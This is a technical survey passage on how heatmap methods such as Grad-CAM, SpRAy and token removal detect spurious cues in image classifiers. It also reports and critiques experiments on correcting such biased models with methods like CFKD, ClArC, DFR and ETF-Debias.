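Two planted-cue experiments used Grad-CAM itself, and their results seem to conflict. In Birchfield (2026), *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a small network learned to distinguish cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide photographs. A second network learned from the same photographs with a white square, five pixels wide, added to the top-left corner of every automobile image. The second network was 98.0% accurate on test images with the square and 63.0% accurate on images without it, so it clearly relied on the square. The first network was 83.5% accurate with the square and 86.5% accurate without it.

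The book then reports how often a heatmap's brightest point fell inside the square, which covers only about 2% of the image.

| Network and test images | Pixel gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares, square present | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with squares, square present | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares, square absent | 56% | 92% |

When the square is present, this is a clear success at confirming a suspected cue, and the sound network caused no false alarms. The 92% is more surprising because it suggests that Grad-CAM can reveal a shortcut from images that do not contain the cue.

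In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) give an example in which Grad-CAM failed to reveal the cue. They put a red square in the bottom-right corner of training photographs of sheep and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without a red square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and did not indicate that the missing square had caused the error. Bacha and George regard this as unavoidable for any method that uses only the test image.

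Neither result is strong evidence. Bacha and George show a single Grad-CAM map. Birchfield's percentages cover a test set, but the book doesn't give the number of images or the class the maps explain. According to its preface, an AI model wrote the book from course notes that were also AI-written. The experiment therefore needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on the 92%.

#### Why an empty corner might light up

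The CAM formula predicts the result for the sheep. In a ResNet, a cell of the map can be bright only if some feature is active there. Suppose that a network's "sheep" score depends on a wool feature with a weight of 1 and a red-square feature with a weight of 3. In a photograph without the square, the wool feature has a value of 2 in one cell and the red-square feature is zero everywhere. The CAM for "sheep" is then 2 in that cell and 0 in the empty corner. If adding a square to the corner raises the red-square feature to 1 there, the CAM in the corner becomes 3, making it the brightest cell. The network relies on the square equally in both cases, but the map shows this only when the square is present.

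Birchfield explains the bright empty corner by saying that the network's "internal machinery is anchored to that spot". This is doubtful because the network pools each feature map before its final layer, so it has no weights reserved for the top-left corner. At least three other explanations are possible.

The photograph may contain something similar to the cue, such as a patch of white sky in the top-left corner. That patch could activate the feature that responds to the square, and the corner would then really raise the "automobile" score. The edge of the image may also matter, because convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around their input. A filter can learn to respond to a bright area with that border above it and to its left, which would let it detect the top-left corner without any position-specific weights.

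Blank maps could produce the same result. If nothing in a photograph counts in favour of the class, the ReLU sets every cell of the Grad-CAM map to zero. Software that looks for the maximum of such a map typically returns the first cell, at the top left, so a blank map would count as a perfect hit. This could account for part of Grad-CAM's higher figure, but not for the whole result, since the pixel gradient also peaked in the empty corner in 56% of the images and is rarely zero everywhere. Moving the square to the bottom right, where Bacha and George had theirs, would remove this source of error.

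The experiments also differ in image size, amount of training (the ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet) and choice of photographs. Bacha and George chose a photograph of a misclassified sheep, while Birchfield counted all the test images. A direct comparison would have to run both networks on both tasks and record the whole map instead of its peak.

#### Detection or error

Whether a map should highlight an empty corner depends on what the map is meant to show. If it shows what contributed to the score in this photograph, it should highlight the corner only if removing the corner's contents changes the score. For a plain dark corner, removal normally wouldn't, so the highlight would be an error. If the map shows where a change would affect the score, the highlight may be correct, because painting a white square there would change the prediction from cat to automobile. The pixel gradient is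 closer to this second meaning, but it is only a rough guide, because a filter that responds to white squares may not respond at all to a slightly brighter corner.

Researchers have treated this kind of highlighting both as correct and as an error. Cardozo and colleagues designed their ideal heatmap to highlight the place where the stripe would be, even in pictures of that class without a stripe. The test with a blind region counted every highlight there as an error, but the network in that test could never use the region.

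The highlight could be useful to someone looking for unknown shortcuts, whichever meaning applies. A single map with a bright empty corner looks like noise. If most of the maps in a test set peak in the same empty corner, something systematic must be wrong with either the network or the map, and grouping many maps by their pattern can make this visible. A removal test can then show which is at fault. Birchfield adds that these tools catch a shortcut "only if you know to check", and this applies to the experiment itself, because the percentages were calculated using the known position of the square.

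### Looking in the training images

If the test image doesn't contain the cue, one can look for it where the network learned it. Bacha and George do this in two steps. They first measure how closely a training image z is related to a test image t, using

C(z, t) = cos( ∇L(z), ∇L(t) )

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which moving the network's weights changes the loss on z fastest, and ∇L(t) is the same for t. C is near 1 if training on z also reduces the loss on t, and negative if training on z increases it. Calculating how C would change with each pixel of the training image gives a heatmap of the parts of that image that matter for the test image.

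For the sheep that the network misclassified as a cow, the most influential training images were sheep with a red square. If every sheep in the training set had a square, as the description implies, this ranking alone reveals little, because any influential sheep would have had one. The useful information comes from the heatmaps, which highlighted the square more than the animal. When the researchers increased the share of sheep with squares, the network relied more on the square and the heatmaps highlighted it more strongly.

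They also checked whether the highlighted pixels have the effect the method claims. For 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, they kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour and trained the network for one step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078. With a random 20% of the pixels, it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer clear at 70%.

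With this approach, a person who knew nothing about the red square could start from an image that lacks it and discover it in the training image. Adebayo and colleagues were less optimistic about influential training images, because in their tests someone had to choose a test image with the cue to find it in the training set. The sheep example suggests that a misclassified image can be used instead, but it is one example. The method also needs access to the training data, and a heatmap of a training image is no better at showing a tint or a blur than a heatmap of a test image.

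### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal test than convolutional networks do because they can process an image with patch tokens missing, so a researcher can leave a patch out instead of covering it with grey. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove an image's 196 tokens one at a time and measure how much the probability of the correct class falls. A heatmap of these falls shows the actual effect of removing each patch, so a bright patch is certain to affect the answer. Researchers can make this map without knowing what the cue is.

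They then compare the influence outside the object's bounding box with the influence inside it. One index divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other does the same with the largest values. An index above 1 means that the surroundings have more influence than the object. Suppose the box contains four tokens with an influence of 0.1 each, a watermark elsewhere occupies one token with an influence of 0.3, and the other 191 tokens have none. The index of averages is (0.3/192)/0.1, or about 0.016, which suggests no problem, but the index of maxima is 0.3/0.1 = 3, which exposes the watermark.

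Kang and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet validation set, excluding 11,221 images in which the box covered nearly the whole image. They compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On images that all three classified correctly, the index of maxima averaged 0.64 for ordinary training with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, two methods that pretrain a network without labels. Reliance on the surroundings therefore depends on the training method as well as the images. The researchers also sorted images by the index and found photographs in which the most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

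Finding such images is a form of discovery, but a high index doesn't mean the cue is spurious, so someone still has to look at the images and judge the cue. The classes with the highest averages included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". A space bar appears in a photograph of a whole keyboard, and the rest of the keyboard is reasonable evidence for it. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found that inconsistent boxes, tiny objects, near-identical classes and people beside sports equipment explained many of the scores.

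The index also misses some cues. It misses a tint on the object because the tint lies inside the box. A blurred background lies outside the box, but removing one blurred patch leaves all the others, so each token may appear unimportant. For the same reason, the index can miss a large watermark that covers several tokens. Removing groups of tokens would help, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

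### Reading concepts from the network's weights

No heatmap shows what the network recognised in the bright area. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find out by breaking a vision transformer's internal signals into concepts such as "wheels" or "graffiti" and tracing how they influence one another. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using only a few active features at a time. People interpret each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The links between features form what Chen and colleagues call a concept circuit.

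One method for finding spurious cues starts from the feature with the most influence on a class and examines the features that feed into it. For each of these, it compares the strength of the link with how often the two features are active together in pictures of the class, taken from three different collections. The link's strength comes from the transcoder's weights and is the same for every image. A strong link to a feature that rarely appears with the class suggests a spurious cue, since the network has learned to use something that the class usually lacks. No one has to suspect the cue beforehand, and it doesn't have to occupy a particular place in the image.

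For a transformer trained on ImageNet, this method identified graffiti as a spurious cue for "freight car" and bird feeders as a spurious cue for "hummingbird". Both findings agree with earlier research. The demonstration covers only these two classes, so it does not show how many cues the method would miss or how many harmless features it would flag. A rare but proper feature of a freight car, such as an unusual type of door, would also be strongly linked to the class but seldom appear with it.

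There is better evidence that the circuits describe the networks correctly. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers replaced the ten most important concepts with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not reduce it. DINO's accuracy fell only from 76% to 62%.

Chen and colleagues also used circuits to suppress a cue in Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. In a CLIP-based classifier, they found the concepts that were active on only one of the two backgrounds and replaced them with their averages. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of random active concepts lowered accuracy on water birds on land to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered. But the researchers already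 knew the cue and had separated the images by background, so the experiment did not test whether circuits can reveal an unknown one.

The search for unknown cues has a more basic limit, because it works only if the cue is rare in the pictures used for counting. Most photographs of boats in any collection show water. A feature for water would therefore be strongly linked to "boat" and often appear with it, so the method would classify it as a proper cause. Finding that shortcut would require pictures of boats on land, which someone would have to think to collect.

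## Correcting the model and using the map as a guide

If a network recognises boats by the water around them, the lasting fix is to change the network. Uncorrected heatmaps can still help people spot a possible cue. Once someone has changed the network so that it stops relying on that cue, the same CAM formula gives a new map. A misleading map does less harm as a guide than as an explanation, because anyone can test the changed network on pictures where the cue is missing or points to the wrong class.

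### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

A developer who looks at heatmaps one by one may never reach the pictures that contain the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who studied the horse pictures with copyright notices, proposed a method called SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) that sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups. Delzer and Bender describe the steps. The first is to make a heatmap h for every picture, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The next is to compare the heatmaps in pairs:

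s(h, h′) = exp( −‖h − h′‖² / 2σ² )

The similarity s is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge, and σ sets how fast it falls. Suppose the map for one photograph has 2 on the dog and 3 on the snow, the map for a second has 2.2 on the dog and 2.8 on the snow, and the map for a third has 5 on the dog and 0 on the snow. With σ = 1, the first two maps have a similarity of 0.96, while the first and third have a similarity of about 0.0001. The first two therefore belong together, and the third shows a different way of reaching the answer "dog".

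With thousands of maps, SpRAy keeps only the links between close neighbours and stores them in a table S. It then calculates the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the row totals of S. The first few eigenvectors of L give each map coordinates that place strongly linked maps near each other. A clustering program, or a person looking at a two-dimensional plot, can then pick out the groups. Delzer and Bender show this for handwritten digits, using a training set in which half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps of the zeros formed two clusters, one for those the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

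Comparing maps pixel by pixel works best for a cue with a fixed position, such as a tag in the corner. A bird feeder that appears in a different place in each picture would produce very different maps. SpRAy can avoid part of this problem by using relevance scores from a deeper layer. Different features there may respond to a tint and to an object's shape even if the two overlap in the picture, so SpRAy can separate some cues that no ordinary heatmap can. A person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether the model's strategy for those pictures is legitimate.

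The clusters also give each picture a label for whether the cue is present. Together with the class, this label divides the pictures into groups, such as blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. Many methods for correcting a model need these groups.

### Heatmaps as input to other methods

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) first measured whether Grad-CAM highlights a known cue. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few men have blond hair, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can use a person's sex as a shortcut. A segmentation model outlined the hair and the face in each picture. The researchers kept the parts of each heatmap with a value of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated their IoU with each outline. In pictures where the shortcut conflicts with the label, these parts overlapped clearly more with the face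 than with the hair.

This is consistent with the network relying on sex, but the face is only a rough proxy for sex. Long hair also suggests that a person is a woman, but it lies inside the hair outline. The face is compact, while hair often forms a narrow band around it that a coarse map covers badly. Repeating the measurement on a network that does not use sex would show how much of the difference comes from these shapes.

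Marani and colleagues then used the maps to improve three existing methods for finding groups of pictures on which a network fails. DOMINO and FACTS cluster pictures by their content, as represented by CLIP, and by the network's errors. Bias-to-Text captions the pictures and finds words typical of the misclassified ones. Before applying these methods, the researchers kept only the part of each picture where the map was bright. The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked pictures in a discovered group that really belonged to it, without and with the heatmaps. NICO++ is a collection of pictures of objects in different surroundings, used here in three versions with increasingly strong cues.

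| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90% → 92% | 87% → 90% | 24% → 25%, 24% → 24%, 24% → 25.4% |
| Bias-to-Text | 92% → 97% | 64% → 70% | not tested |
| FACTS | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 55% → 60%, 60.8% → 66.7%, 61% → 65% |

The heatmaps never made the results worse, but most of the gains were small. FACTS already found the right images without heatmaps on two of the datasets.

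Marani and colleagues also addressed the more important question of whether better groups lead to a better network. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy in the group where the network is least accurate. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 47.0%. Training with groups from Bias-to-Text raised this to 87.8%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 91.0%. Training with the true groups reached only 88.4%, so a difference of three points between methods may be partly chance.

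Marani and colleagues also used the discovered words in prompts for CLIP, without training a network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.0% to 63.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.5% to 78.2% on CelebA. They report an improvement on every dataset, but their figures show a drop on the NICO++ version with the strongest cue, from a printed 77.1% without heatmaps to 74.6% with them. The printed average for the older method, without heatmaps, is 75.0%, and an average cannot be lower than the worst group, so the two numbers are probably swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy still fell slightly, from 75.0% to 74.6%.

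A heatmap can also guide the creation of new training pictures. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) start with training pictures that a network misclassifies. If the network mistakes a dog on a bed for a cat, they make a Grad-CAM++ map for "cat" and keep the bright area, which they expect to contain the bed. An image generator then repaints the rest to match the true label, "dog". Adding these pictures to the training set weakens the network's association between beds and cats.

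Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs in different surroundings, from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds, and from 45.6% to 69.6% on CelebA. Generating pictures without a heatmap raised it to 68.8%, 73.5% and 64.5%, respectively, so the heatmap accounts for about half of the gain on MetaShift and Waterbirds and about a fifth on CelebA.

Marani and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a cue that has no specific location in the image, such as noise or the overall brightness a particular scanner produces. Li and colleagues' method has the same limit because it has to cut the cue out and keep it.

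### Five corrections with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting a network under difficult but realistic conditions, with few training pictures and a very strong cue. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

- Squares, a set of artificial pictures in which the class depends on the brightness of a small red square and the cue is the brightness of the background.
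- CelebA Smiling, in which the cue is the opacity of a watermark in the lower right corner.
- CelebA Blond, in which the cue is the person's sex.
- Camelyon17, a set of microscope pictures of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose pictures have different colour casts.
- Follicles, a set of 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers determines the stage, but follicles at the later stage are usually larger, so size is a natural cue.

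For each of the first four, the researchers made two versions with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue agrees with the label in 98% of the pictures of each class, which leaves eight training and two validation pictures in each of the two groups where it disagrees. In the asymmetric version, only one class has this imbalance and the other is split evenly, so there is one small group. The researchers left Follicles with its original, milder imbalance.

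A network that uses only the cue gets 98% of the symmetric validation pictures right. Its accuracy is 100% in the two large groups and 0% in the two small ones, so its average accuracy over the four groups is 50%. The ordinary network trained on Squares came close to this, with 97.5% accuracy on the validation pictures. On the test set, its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. Delzer and Bender therefore judged each correction mainly by average group accuracy.

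All five corrections started from the same trained ResNet-18 for each dataset:

- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) continues training but gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses. It needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few pictures in a small group.
- Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, retrains only the final layer, on a set with equally many pictures from every group. In the dog-and-snow network, this would change the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 but leave the feature maps as they are. It works only if the earlier layers already respond to the dog.
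- P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) finds the direction v in the network's features that separates pictures with the cue from pictures of the same class without it. It then replaces each picture's features a by a − (v · (a − z))v, where v has length 1 and z is the average for pictures without the cue. If v is the snow feature and z has no snow, the dog photograph's features change from 1 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.
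- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty, (v · ∇S)², on how strongly the score S responds to it. For the dog-and-snow network, the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25. It resembles the penalties on heatmaps, except that it applies to a feature instead of a region.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, uses an image generator to make small, realistic changes to a picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If a bolder watermark turns the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", but the mouth is the same, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the picture joins the training set.

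CFKD doesn't need group labels, but it does need a teacher, which in practice would be an expert. In the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked.

#### Results with the true groups

The table gives the average group accuracy on the test pictures, in percent. Every method that needs group labels received the correct ones.

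| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
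| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average (calculated) | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC did best on two. Both failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the simplest method, DFR, came first.

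Although the averages improved, several of these networks are not "debiased" because they still perform badly on some groups. CFKD raised worst-group accuracy on asymmetric CelebA Smiling from 1.0% to 84.4%, but on the symmetric version it reached only 51.2%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The test conditions probably put DFR and Group DRO at the greatest disadvantage. DFR's balanced set had only 32 pictures on every dataset except Follicles, and the networks had usually memorised them already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On Follicles, where the set had 372 pictures and the network misclassified some of them, DFR gained 10.2 points. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on new pictures, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same data.

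Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch. Li and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on blond hair as 86.3% with the full CelebA dataset. With Delzer and Bender's much smaller versions, it reached 39.4% and 43.0%. The networks also differed, but the gap is a good reason not to apply the ranking to projects with plenty of data.

#### Why SpRAy struggled

Developers rarely have correct group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy. On four of the nine datasets, including both versions of CelebA Blond, they could not obtain usable labels. For the other five, the table shows how average group accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones.

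| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
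| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

SpRAy labelled nearly all pictures correctly only on Squares, where the background brightness is simple and obvious. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 pictures to one of the small groups, and only six of them belonged there. The watermark was present in every picture and varied continuously in opacity, which makes it harder to separate than a tag that is either present or absent. Ten pictures per small group (training and validation together) may also be too few to form a recognisable cluster, especially for a cue as complex as a person's sex.

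SpRAy sometimes grouped the pictures by a cue other than the intended one. In Camelyon17, it found a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital, all of which showed healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour. These clusters were useless as labels for the intended cue, but they might be useful to someone looking for unknown cues. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the black bar or the background colour, so they could not measure whether the network relied on either.

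The successful cases also required a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data. They tried many settings, and the choice of layer mattered most. An intermediate layer worked better for the background brightness in Squares, while a late layer usually worked better for the other datasets. Good clusters sometimes came from poor-looking heatmaps, and clear heatmaps did not reliably produce them. The researchers could recognise a good result because they knew the cue, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced it.

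#### Choosing a network with two pictures

Some results improved with the worse labels, which suggests that something other than label quality affected them. Delzer and Bender attribute this mainly to how they chose among the many networks that each method produced with different settings. They picked the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures, but each small group had only two validation pictures.

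With two pictures, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. In the symmetric version, a network that guesses on the small groups has a one in 16 chance of getting all four pictures right. If a developer tries 100 settings and the guesses are independent, about six networks will get all four right by luck.

Some of the settings chosen in the experiments were clearly bad. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, applying the correction after the first layer worked best on the validation pictures, but applying it after the sixth worked best on the test pictures. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC network reached 76.6%, while one that differed only in how it calculated the cue's direction would have reached 81.1%.

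Wrong labels made the choice of network even less reliable. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels on CelebA Smiling, one of the 20 highest-ranked networks performed about as well on the test pictures as the best network with true labels. So the correction had worked, but the mislabeled validation pictures led the researchers to choose a much worse network. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation accuracy was no better than choosing at random, and the selected RR-ClArC network did worse than the uncorrected one.

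More validation images from the small groups would help every method. If these images are hard to find, it may be better to keep some for checking a correction than to use them all for training.

### Before-and-after heatmaps

Papers on correcting models often print a few heatmaps from before and after the correction as proof that it worked. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for a method called ETF-Debias, which is based on the observation that a network learns the shortcut early in training and rarely unlearns it later. The method therefore supplies the shortcut ready-made during training, by adding to each picture's features a list of numbers that depends only on the cue, for instance one list for dark animals and another for bright ones. The final layer can use this list for whatever the cue predicts, which leaves the rest of the network to learn what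 the cue does not predict. At test time, the method replaces the list with zeros.

The extra lists are fixed and point in directions as far apart as possible. If the cue has B possible values, the cosine of the angle between any two lists is −1/(B − 1), so two lists point in opposite directions and three are 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). An additional loss trains the network to predict the cue from the list. The method requires cue labels for all training pictures.

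The printed class activation maps come from pictures in which the cue does not match the label. The bright areas often lie on the background or on a detail such as a beard in the ordinary network, and more on the object or on other parts of the face in the corrected one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network's attention is "significantly rectified", but they do not explain how they selected the pictures, and they give no score for the maps.

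A few selected pictures can show that retraining sometimes moves the bright area onto the object, but not how often. Suppose it does so in 20% of pictures and moves the bright area off the object in another 20%, so that there is no improvement overall. A test set of 1,000 pictures would still contain about 200 convincing examples. A fair comparison would score all the maps, or a random sample. It would also include a second ordinary network, because retraining can change the maps even without any correction.

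Location also cannot identify several of the cues in this study. In the Dogs & Cats dataset, the cue is the animal's colour, since most training pictures show dark cats or bright dogs. In the coloured digits, it is the digit's colour, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10, it is a distortion such as blur or noise that covers the entire picture, including the object. A bright area on the animal is equally consistent with a network that uses the animal's shape and one that uses its colour. The table shows this for three simple rules.

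| What the network uses | Bright area | Accuracy on dark cats and bright dogs | Accuracy on bright cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Animal | 100% | 100% |
| Colour, as in training | Animal | 100% | 0% |
| Colour, reversed | Animal | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy on pictures where the cue and the label disagree is therefore much stronger evidence than the maps. Wang and colleagues report this accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for three datasets whose test sets contain only such pictures. The percentage in the first column is the share of training pictures in which the cue and the label disagreed.

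| Dataset and cue | Ordinary training | ETF-Debias |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old; cue: sex (0.5%) | 53.3% | 73.6% |
| Faces, young or old; cue: sex (5%) | 78.9% | 94.0% |
| Dogs & Cats; cue: colour (1%) | 52.0% | 80.1% |
| Six human actions; cue: place (1%) | 68.0% | 72.8% |

A network that judged age only by sex would get every picture in the face test wrong. The corrected network scored 94.0% on the whole test set rather than on a few selected examples, so it gave the right answer against the cue in nearly every picture. The gains in the same table are uneven. Action recognition improved by less than five points, even though it is the task where a map could best separate the cue from the object, because the place, which is the cue, is mostly in the background.

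One weakness of these test sets is that a network that had learned the colour rule in reverse would also get 100% on bright cats and dark dogs. Such an extreme overcorrection is unlikely, but a milder one could raise the score. Also reporting accuracy on the usual combinations would rule this out.

Li and colleagues' paper contains a similar pair of claims. In their examples from Waterbirds, the ordinary network's maps are bright on the background, while the corrected network's are mostly bright on the bird. But the corrected network misclassified 22.1% of the pictures in its worst group. The maps may be accurate for the birds shown, but they reveal little about the pictures the network still misclassifies.

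### When both the model and the map are right

Checking a corrected network should begin with the uncorrected one. Removing the cue should change the uncorrected network's answers, and its heatmap should highlight the cue. If that network relies on the cue but its heatmap doesn't highlight it, the cue's absence from the corrected network's heatmap doesn't show that the correction worked. This may happen when the cue is a tint on the object, for example, or when the cue's absence decides the answer.

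After the correction, the network's accuracy should be high and about equal whether the cue agrees or disagrees with the label. Equal accuracy alone is not enough, because a network that guesses also has no gap between groups. The test also needs enough pictures in each group. With 400 per group, as in the Squares test set, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about five points in either direction, while a result from only two pictures is practically useless.

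Adding the cue to some pictures and removing it from others is a more direct test, because everything else in each picture stays the same. If the correction worked, the network's answers should rarely change in any class. The test would also reveal a network that still relies on the cue's absence, as the skin lesion network did after the usual penalty on its map.

The heatmaps need a separate test, because a sound network can still have a bad map. Heatmaps from before and after the correction should be compared using the same formula, layer and explained class, on all test pictures or a random sample. If the network averages its feature maps before a single final layer, an ordinary CAM from the last convolutional layer correctly divides the score among the map's cells. For other networks, deletion tests should show that the bright areas affect the corrected network's answer more than random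 areas of the same size do. These tests are best run separately for each group, since a good average can hide poor maps in a small group.

Maps that have moved to the object give false reassurance if adding the cue still changes many of the network's answers, and maps that still highlight the cue may be a false alarm if adding it has no effect. It is reasonable to conclude that both kinds of test are right only when they agree, and then only for the cue in question. A network that no longer uses the colour cast in Camelyon17 could still use the black bar, so it also needs testing on pictures from a hospital whose data was not used in training.
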